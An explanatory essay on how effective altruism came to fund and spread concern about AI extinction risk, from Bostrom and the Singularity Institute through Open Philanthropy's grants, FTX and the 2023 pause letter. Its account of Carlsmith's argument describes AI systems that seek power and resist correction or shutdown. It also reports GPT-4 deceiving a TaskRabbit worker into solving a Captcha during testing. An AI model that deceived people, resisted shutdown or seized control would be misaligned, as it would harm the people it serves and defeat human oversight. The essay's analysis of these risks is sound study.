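# Effective altruism and the spread of concern about AI extinction risk

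## What effective altruism is and why it took AI extinction risk seriously

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2009, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then do it. It began with charitable giving, and *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. They founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities that achieve the most with it. Seventeen people at the new Centre for Effective Altruism chose the movement's name on 3 December 2011, according to *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019). Many adherents now work at the leading AI companies because they believe advanced AI could do enormous good but could also destroy humanity.

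### The terms, and who belongs to what

MacAskill defines effective altruism as both using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and acting on the answers. "Good" means wellbeing, at least as a first approximation, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. The definition doesn't require anyone to give, and 80 per cent of EA leaders in a 2015 survey wanted to leave out any duty of sacrifice. It also doesn't specify a cause, so someone can be an effective altruist and think the worry about AI is a mistake.

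An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) sorted such risks into four classes, only one of which is extinction. In the others, humanity survives but stagnates permanently, or develops in an irreparably flawed way, or flourishes for a time and then falls into ruin. A world in which AI systems ruled forever over a captive human population would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, but not as extinction, in which everybody dies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that writers on AI conflate the two. They propose reading "existential" as "extinction", since most of the debate is about extinction. The difference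 still matters because the most careful versions of the AI argument conclude that humans would lose control, and a further step is needed to show that they would die out.

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) roughly defines longtermism as the view that making the far future go better is among the most important moral tasks of the present. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) makes the stronger claim that effects on the far future matter more than any other feature of what people do today. A person can accept the first view and reject the second, or do EA work on malaria and reject both.

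Outsiders often confuse EA with the rationalist community, which grew up around the blog LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe the rationalists as a subculture that values inconvenient truths and tries to settle questions by calculation. Yudkowsky's institute was working on the dangers of AI by 2005, before EA had a name, and the two communities mixed heavily in the 2010s. AI safety is a separate research field that studies how to make AI systems robust and secure, how to find out what goes on inside them (interpretability), and how to make them act as humans intend (alignment). An engineer can spend a career in AI safety without caring about effective altruism, and many of the more than 150,000 donors who have followed the advice of GiveWell, the charity evaluator closest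 to EA, may never have read LessWrong.

### Ranking causes, with a worked sum

Effective altruists compare problems on three counts: scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how far extra effort would help). The three roughly multiply, so a huge problem scores badly if nobody can do anything about it or if it already gets a lot of money. The movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, uses pandemics as an example. The United States spends about $8 billion a year on preventing them and about $280 billion on counterterrorism, though terrorists have killed around 500,000 people in fifty years and COVID-19 killed over 21 million.

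AI does well on the first two counts. Everyone's life is at stake, and the same introduction puts the number of alignment researchers at a few thousand, compared with hundreds of thousands or more people making AI systems more powerful. The case is weakest on tractability. Greaves and MacAskill, who favour the work, admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence of what spending on AI safety achieves. They also call neglectedness crucial to their argument, and are unsure the argument would hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on the long-term future. If they are right about neglectedness, EA's reason for funding the spread of concern about AI weakens as that concern spreads.

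Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme costs $20 million and cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $2,500. That is cheaper than bednets, which GiveWell estimates save a child's life for about $5,500. If the programme cut the risk by only one in a billion, it would save 8 lives in expectation at $2.5 million each, about 450 times the cost per life of bednets. The programme would match bednets if it cut the risk by about one in 2.2 million, but nobody can measure the difference between one in a million and one in a billion.

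The second programme seems worthwhile after all if we count future people. Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate supposes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with 10 billion lives in each century, or 10<sup>14</sup> (a hundred trillion) in total. At one in a billion, the programme would save an expected 100,000 of those lives, at $200 each. Their main estimate, which allows for space settlement and digital minds, is 10<sup>24</sup> lives. With that many at stake, almost any cut in the risk does more good than almost anything else. The argument also needs the moral premise that it is a loss if happy people never come to exist. Some moral philosophers deny this, arguing that extinction leaves no one behind to be worse off. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI is a special case, because an AI that took over might fill the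 future with minds whose lives could go well or badly.

The large estimate of future lives is also questionable. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that humanity has to survive every later century too. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, as many longtermists roughly believe, and stays there, then getting through this century adds only four more on average (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on). That is 40 billion future lives, compared with a hundred trillion in the restricted estimate. When Thorstad put background risk of this size into a published costing of a $250 billion biosecurity programme, one of its three models' estimates of the cost per year of life saved rose from $31–$1,600 to $12,500–$625,000. Here is what the same correction does to the invented programme.

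| Lives at stake | Cost per life if risk falls by one in a million | Cost per life if risk falls by one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | $2,500 | $2.5 million |
| 48 billion (the living, plus the future under a constant 20% risk per century, after Thorstad) | about $420 | about $420,000 |
| 100 trillion (restricted estimate of Greaves and MacAskill) | $0.20 | $200 |

Oddly, this means that the more dangerous we think the world is, the less we should expect to gain from saving it once. Longtermists can avoid this conclusion if the danger is temporary, high now and very low for ever after. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, makes a related argument, quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. That may be right, but the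 astronomical figures then depend on a belief about the distant future that seems hard to test.

### Why critics distrust the small probabilities

One of the sharpest early criticisms came from within EA circles. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) criticized people who rank charities by multiplying guesses together, including those who held that "any imaginable probability of success" made charities working to prevent extinction the best use of donations. The problem with this method is that it gives a wild guess as much weight as a careful measurement.

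GiveWell's remedy was to combine every estimate with what one already believed. Suppose long experience suggests that an action is usually worth about 0, give or take 1 unit, and someone claims that a particular action is worth X units, with a margin of error that is also X. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, gives an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the larger claim deserves less weight. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. The result depends on the error growing in proportion to the claim. A large figure for the benefit of AI safety work would survive the adjustment if someone could estimate it tightly, but so far nobody can.

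The extreme case is known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic to harm a vast number of people if refused. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can always name a number big enough to make paying look like the better bet. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a similar choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but most people would think it acceptable to save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill consider this problem one of the most likely ways for strong longtermism to fail.

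Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI is not that sort of gamble. They suggest that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, and people wear cycle helmets against smaller risks than that. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, compares AI safety work to voting, where one person's chance of deciding the result is also tiny. These replies work better for a government than for a single donor. At the same rate, a gift of $10,000 would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that matters are "less clear" there. The chance that a given programme makes the difference is also separate from the chance of the catastrophe itself, which might be quite large, though showing that requires an argument about AI.

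### The argument that AI could end humanity

Stripped down, the argument has three premises.

1. People will build AI systems more capable than humans at the things that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
2. The goals of those systems may not match what people want.
3. People may be unable to correct or stop the systems once the mismatch shows.

If all three hold, humanity could permanently lose control of its future and might die out. Misuse, such as terrorists using AI to design pathogens, could cause disaster even if none of the three holds.

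The first premise rests on the claims that the human brain is not an upper limit on intelligence and that there is money to be made by surpassing it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip runs about ten million times faster. For years the standard objection was that this was speculation. As late as 2024, Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, was dismissing futuristic predictions about AI's capabilities. The objection is weaker now that leading systems solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems and write advanced code. Critics can still doubt whether skill at such tasks carries over to running a long campaign for power in the physical world.

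People usually support the second premise with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and then could not eat. It is hard to write down everything one wants. Worse, almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, since it can achieve little otherwise. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, which requires neither malice nor consciousness. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell finds the picture implausible, and doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everybody. The usual answer is that a machine could understand our values without being motivated by them. Another objection, which I think is at least as strong as Mitchell's, starts from how developers work.

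Developers train AI systems towards goals they like and test the results. They do not pick at random from all possible goals, most of which, believers often say, leave no room for humans. Carlsmith grants a version of this point, noting that humans can steer much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. It is still unclear whether humans can steer AI development well enough.

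The third premise follows partly from the second. A system that has a goal also has a reason to resist anyone who would change the goal or switch the system off. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the fallout is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Opponents reply that people would have many chances to notice trouble and step in. The strength of this reply depends on how fast AI improves. In the classic version of the argument, an AI improves itself repeatedly, and those chances pass too quickly for people to use them. Carlsmith relies much less on such rapid improvement, which makes the argument easier to believe but also leaves more time for correction.

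Carlsmith, who wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder, split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held. The combined probability falls quickly as premises are added: six at 60 per cent each give less than 5 per cent. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5 per cent for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, revised in May 2022 to more than 10 per cent. Carlsmith calls these personal judgements highly unstable. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still quotes that verdict, and adds a concern that AI systems that do not put power first may lose influence to those that do. People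 who argue about the subject aloud appeal more often to misaligned goals than to the intelligence gap. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traced the case from misaligned goals in 14 chains of reasoning by 12 speakers, and the case from the intelligence gap in six chains by four.

Estimates like Carlsmith's change the earlier calculation. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and guessed that $1 billion would avert one such catastrophe in a hundred. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, that comes to $12,500 per life saved, which is more than bednets cost per life saved. If the chance is 10 per cent, the cost falls to $125. (Both figures assume the catastrophe kills everyone, which the one Carlsmith describes might not.) The one-in-a-hundred guess is the least supported number in the calculation, but if it is roughly right, a person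 who finds the AI argument convincing can put AI first without accepting longtermism.

### What "mainstream" means

Whether concern about AI extinction has become mainstream depends on whether one looks at official texts, law, company statements, expert opinion or public opinion. These differ in strength as evidence. A government can name the risk in a declaration and then do nothing, whereas a law that binds AI companies imposes a burden on someone. Company statements come from people who know the technology but also sell it. A survey of many researchers is a better guide to expert opinion than the views of a famous few. Poll results change with the wording of the question, and a later section covers the figures. An idea can become mainstream while plenty of people still reject it, but only if officials, researchers and voters come to treat it as a position they have to answer and can no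 longer ignore.

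## How AI risk became an effective altruist cause, 2000 to 2022

The fear that machines might displace people is much older than effective altruism. *Timeline of AI safety* lists an 1863 essay in which the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that intelligent machines would eventually replace humans as the dominant form of life. The modern argument starts with the British mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines takes intelligence, a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. That condition covers most of what people now call the alignment problem, but nobody set up an organisation to work on it until 2000.

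Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 to build a self-improving AI. (It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.) Campos and Schiff describe its original aim as speeding up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. It turned to the dangers in 2005, after the staff realised that such a system might kill everyone. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks had already listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might die out. His 2003 paper described the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can into paperclips because that is the only goal it was given. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. Both groups had close ties to transhumanism, which hopes that technology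 will take people beyond their present biological limits. The early money came largely from two rich enthusiasts, the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

### The case against funding the Singularity Institute

Future effective altruists encountered the idea of AI risk before their movement had a name. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007, and that year they got to know several people who took Yudkowsky's views seriously. These acquaintances passed on Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good, and argued that AI was an especially important part of it. Karnofsky later described his reaction in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He found the topic fascinating and could follow the basic logic, but he gave most weight to the fact that hardly anyone with relevant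 expertise endorsed it. He thought that if so many people found the idea silly, they probably had a reason. In a blog post, GiveWell (2010) wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but also that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor.

Donors kept asking, and in 2011 Karnofsky put the question to Tallinn in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) wrote up. Tallinn hoped for safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it strayed from expected behaviour. But he agreed that it was hard to value them so long before anyone might need them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

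Karnofsky posted his full critique in May 2012 on LessWrong, where the Institute's supporters would read it. He had three objections to the theory. The first was that a "Friendly" AI, one built to maximize a goal in line with human values, would be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if the Institute had a formal argument that its design was safe, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent people had checked it, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if anyone switched the machine on. The programmers might have chosen the wrong values, written the right ones down wrongly, or given the machine a faulty model of the world, and by the Institute's own reasoning even a small error could be fatal. Cryptographers often prove a system secure and then discover a mistake in the proof, or in their definition of "secure", but unlike the AI's programmers, they get decades to improve their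 methods.

The second objection concerned the difference between tools and agents. A tool such as Google Maps compares routes and displays the best, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would carry out the best option itself. Almost all software can stop after finding the best option, so Karnofsky thought that very capable AI would probably work as a tool too, and that people could use it to help them make agents safe. The Institute assumed that a powerful AI would be an agent, and it hoped to launch one. Karnofsky concluded that its work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had any, it would raise the risk of extinction.

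Third, the Institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump from specialised programs to a machine that was better at everything. If ordinary software improved gradually instead, it might change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would be useless. Karnofsky thought some of the Institute's work was "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

Karnofsky also criticised the Institute as an organisation. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Its staff seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, though they had little to show for it, and they spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument as Pascal's mugging, and the Institute's own leaders rejected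 it too. He did think existential risk was a promising cause, and he advised donors who shared that view to put their money in a fund for the purpose and wait for better organisations to appear.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new director, conceded most of the organisational charges. One commenter noted that the overdue reforms were standard advice from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. Yudkowsky defended the theory, arguing that the mathematics of a safe tool is not much easier to get right than the mathematics of a safe agent, even though "tool" sounds much safer. Another commenter imagined people handing a machine control anyway by following its long and complicated plans without understanding them. A systems administrator added that question-answering programs tend to turn into agents, because once a program answers reliably,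 its owner gives it the power to act so as not to be bothered any more. AI companies did much the same with chatbots a decade or so later, and this now looks like the best reply in the thread. However, it doesn't support the Institute's own plan, because the objection to launching an all-powerful machine untested never depended on the argument about tools.

### What changed by 2016

Karnofsky had assumed that computer scientists were silent about AI risk because they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he began to meet people who worked on AI, and got the impression that their colleagues had no particular rebuttal in mind and were mostly uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious. In January 2014 his team started a brief investigation of the cause. By June he guessed that nobody was acting on the problem,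 even though action might well help.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that year, and its reception did more than anything else to change Karnofsky's mind. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought it was a clearer, more careful version of what the Institute had been arguing without much success. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it drew a great deal of praise. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that aligning machines' values with people's was a problem. Karnofsky found the book's critics unconvincing, and none that he saw used the argument about tools and agents. Early in 2015, researchers met in Puerto Rico at a conference of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark. Karnofsky thought the open letter that followed was too broad to be an endorsement of Bostrom, but the strong counterarguments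 he had been expecting since 2007 had still not appeared.

The technology had also changed by 2015. Researchers were excited about deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. In his second objection of 2012, Karnofsky had assumed that programmers would be able to see how an AI reached its answer and then choose whether to let it act. That forecast now looked weaker, because it seemed very hard to see inside systems built with these methods at all, and an agent might be quicker to build than a tool.

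These reasons vary in quality. Learning that experts have no rebuttal removes a reason to doubt the argument without giving a reason to believe it. Karnofsky's reasoning was also somewhat circular, because he trusted the argument more after coming to think better of effective altruists, who were among the main people making it. He recognised this danger, and listed an "echo chamber" among his reservations in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). His team asked to talk to 35 AI researchers with whom it had no strong relationship, looking especially for sceptics, and spoke to 25. Most of those with a view were supportive, but most had also given the subject little thought, and a few prominent people whom the team expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk.

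That essay announced that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy, which, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, had grown out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The essay's claims were modest compared with later ones. They concerned "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. He expected AI to do good on balance, and his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify the work anyway. This was the kind of expected-value reasoning that GiveWell had treated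 warily in 2011, though the probabilities here were not tiny.

He was also wary of publicity. He thought that attempts to raise the profile of the risk had already contributed to crude press coverage, and that further attempts might bring premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or worse. So the movement's largest funder began by building relationships with researchers and leading laboratories rather than appealing to the public. That choice shaped the disputes about advocacy after ChatGPT's release, when the concern did reach the public.

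### Money, careers and university centres

Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million for work on AI risk by October 2016, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Most of that went to launch a centre under Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. By 2023 the total had reached $330 million, according to Campos and Schiff, and Open Philanthropy had become the main grantmaker in the field. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a statistical exercise on 107 grants, found that the yearly sum rose by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021. But a linear trend explains only about two-fifths of the variation between years, as one would expect when a single grant can be several times larger than all previous grants combined.

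| Awarded | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.5 million |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million over five years |
| 2019 to 2022 | Open Phil AI Fellowship | about $7.5 million in four yearly classes |
| April 2022 | Alignment research on deep learning systems | about $14.5 million |
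| November 2022 | Center for AI Safety | about $5.2 million |

These grants total about $121 million, of which $85 million went to OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy centre at Georgetown University in Washington. The MIRI grant, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, went to the charity that Karnofsky had refused to recommend five years earlier. He thought its operations had improved, and he no longer held its lack of endorsements against it. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists the money for doctoral students, which fell from $2.3 million for the class of 2019 to $1 million for the class of 2021 before rising again. By 2022 Open Philanthropy could find many more people to fund. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* describes a batch of awards,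 and its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant to the nonprofit that published the best-known statement on extinction risk the following spring.

The movement directed people as well as money towards AI risk. 80,000 Hours, a charity that MacAskill co-founded in 2011, is named after the number of hours in a typical career and advises graduates on how to do good with theirs. By the later 2010s it was steering many of them towards AI safety research and AI policy. Universities were opening centres where they could do this work. Cambridge opened the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Berkeley and Georgetown followed with the centres that Open Philanthropy paid for.

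All this followed from Karnofsky's conclusion in 2015 that no academic field was the home of expertise on the subject, which meant that a funder who agreed had to create the experts. This worked, but it made later expert opinion harder to use as evidence, because some of the researchers who worried about AI in 2023 owed their training or their jobs to a foundation that already shared the worry. Campos and Schiff report the complaint that AI safety had become a "near-monoculture". The complaint doesn't apply to everyone, since Russell, for example, was a leading figure in AI long before Open Philanthropy existed.

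Other donors mattered less, though some gave about as much as Open Philanthropy's mid-sized grants. Thiel seems to have stopped giving to the field after 2015. People who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency gave to MIRI in 2017. Tallinn's grants, many of them for AI safety, reached $15–20 million in 2021, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, mostly because the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum had risen.

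### Into the companies

The new money came with a different view of the problem. Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought alignment was extremely difficult and expected AI to advance suddenly. Campos and Schiff attribute a rival outlook to Karnofsky and two researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who expected more gradual progress and thought the technical problems were less hopeless. On the first view, researchers can learn little about the strong system that matters by experimenting with weak ones. On the second, the best way to learn about safety is to study the most capable models available, which companies own. The inside strategy of trying to reduce risk by working in or with AI companies and governments makes far more sense if the second view is right.

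OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of building safe AI and spreading its benefits widely. Amodei and Christiano attended its founding dinner. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted it $10 million a year for three years. Under the terms described in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy took no shares and said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on risk.

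At first, OpenAI had wanted to distribute AI as broadly as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought that some discoveries might have to stay secret. By 2017 OpenAI had moved towards Open Philanthropy's view. In the same document, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, by then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy was right to disclose this, but the arrangement meant that a funder with few independent sources of expertise was taking advice from its grantee's employees.

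Hoffman (2017) soon objected in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, writing that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement, since it had rich backers and hardly needed the cash but could use the approval of the people most worried about AI. Critics later charged that the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI progress, leaving less time to make AI safe. According to Campos and Schiff, Moskovitz and others replied that OpenAI would not have failed without the grant and would have raised money a little earlier or from someone else.

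That answer is plausible, given OpenAI's other funders, but if the $30 million made no difference to OpenAI, the case for the grant depends entirely on what Karnofsky achieved as a director. Open Philanthropy's own test was whether the partnership produced "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did, and outsiders have had very little evidence to judge that. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start a competitor.

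Dario and Daniela Amodei founded the competitor, Anthropic, at the beginning of 2021, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them (AI Business, *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, 2021). In May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz took part, along with investors from outside the movement such as Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Sam Bankman-Fried led a second round of $580 million in 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 staff. He headed the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then the most famous effective altruist donor. His close colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, as did Tallinn.

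Together the two rounds raised $704 million, more than twice what Open Philanthropy had granted to the whole field by 2023. Effective altruists led both rounds, though they did not provide all the money. The stated purpose was safety research, on the theory that one must build large models to learn how to make them safe. Anyone who doubted that theory would see a third well-funded company trying to build general AI, after DeepMind and OpenAI, with backers who thought such systems might kill everyone.

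### Whether the warnings started the race

Some of the people who had warned that AI could end the world came to fear that their warnings had backfired. Convincing someone of the danger requires first convincing them that AI could be the most powerful technology ever made. An ambitious listener may accept both points and decide to build it before someone less careful does.

Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Thiel, who was then the Singularity Institute's main donor. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which Campos and Schiff call the first AI company with the stated mission of developing AGI. Elon Musk invested $5 million in 2013, according to *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023). The next year he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat".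 *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) sets another of his warnings beside the launch of his own AI company, xAI.

Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015 for research on keeping AI safe, and later that year founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others. Its backers promised $1 billion, far more than philanthropists had spent on AI safety until then. By 2023 Musk and Altman were rivals. Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, noted that they still agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, even though each was trying to reach superintelligence first.

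In a February 2023 post, Altman credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find money when few took the idea seriously, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. That month Altman also posted a selfie with Yudkowsky, and TIME called them an "unlikely pair". Altman may have been teasing a critic. Yudkowsky has written that the harm done by OpenAI's launch outweighs everything else its founders have done with their lives. If he is right, the people who first interested the founders in AGI share some responsibility for that harm.

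It is harder to show that there would have been no race without the warnings about AI risk. Google, which bought DeepMind, had commercial reasons to want better AI whatever anyone in Oxford or Berkeley believed. Deep learning was attracting researchers and investors by 2013 because it worked. The founders' motives were also mixed. In an account published during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI quotes a November 2015 email in which he doubted that a nonprofit was the best structure and suggested an ordinary company, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in choosing that email. The warnings probably did affect who ran the leading companies, and they may have helped DeepMind, the first of them, get funding some years earlier. The case is stronger for DeepMind than for OpenAI because DeepMind had few other potential funders in 2010. Karnofsky guessed in 2012 that the Institute would raise the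 risk of extinction if it had any effect at all. He may have been right, though he was thinking of the machine the Institute might build itself rather than its influence on other people.

### The fall of FTX

For most of 2022 the movement seemed well funded. Bankman-Fried's new foundation, the FTX Future Fund, had begun making grants for AI safety, and researchers could hope for a second donor on the scale of Open Philanthropy. *Timeline of AI safety* records that the fund collapsed along with FTX in November, leaving it uncertain whether many of the projects it had started could continue.

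No funder of that size took its place. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* describes a handful of new grantmakers that appeared in 2023. Four of them were committing a combined $8.5–9.7 million, and it was unclear how much of that was additional money. The field therefore depended on Moskovitz and Tuna even more than before.

The damage to the movement's reputation is harder to measure. Bankman-Fried had said he was making a fortune in order to give it away, an idea that effective altruists had promoted, and leading figures in the movement had welcomed the association. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. Critics who already distrusted the movement's habit of weighing everything by expected value now had an example of someone who talked that way and had taken billions of dollars of customers' money. Most effective altruists had nothing to do with FTX, and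 the fraud has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but many people first heard of effective altruism through the scandal. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

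## The open letters of 2023 and the chief executives who signed

ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to MIT News, and OpenAI's rivals hurried to catch up. Google launched a chatbot called Bard, and Microsoft, which backed OpenAI, put the technology into its Bing search engine. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that passed a simulated bar exam in the company's own tests, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. OpenAI also described how testers had prompted it into tricking a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, into solving a Captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. People who had worried for years that AI could end humanity now had an audience that had tried the technology, although none of this came close to showing that AI could do so.

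### A six-month pause

FLI published the first open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 29 March. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI wanted every major developer to take part in a way that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In the longer term, FLI asked for measures including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing clusters and legal liability for harm. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it explained that companies could keep selling existing products and doing other research.

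The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The closest reference to it is a question about whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which follows questions about propaganda and jobs. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI quoted this statement in the letter and responded, "That point is now."

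FLI's staff wrote the text after consulting Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several nonprofits. Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in its first report. FLI had 27,565 by 5 May, and the total had passed 30,000 by September. The signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three researchers at DeepMind, one of whom, Victoria Krakovna, had co-founded FLI. Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not. Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Meta, had to deny signing, because pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked early.

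FLI has fairly loose ties to effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn co-founded it and sits on its board, and the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* records $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave FLI far more in 2021, in cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch values at $665.8 million. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, FLI denies any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism. That fairly describes its budget, but its letter cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy.

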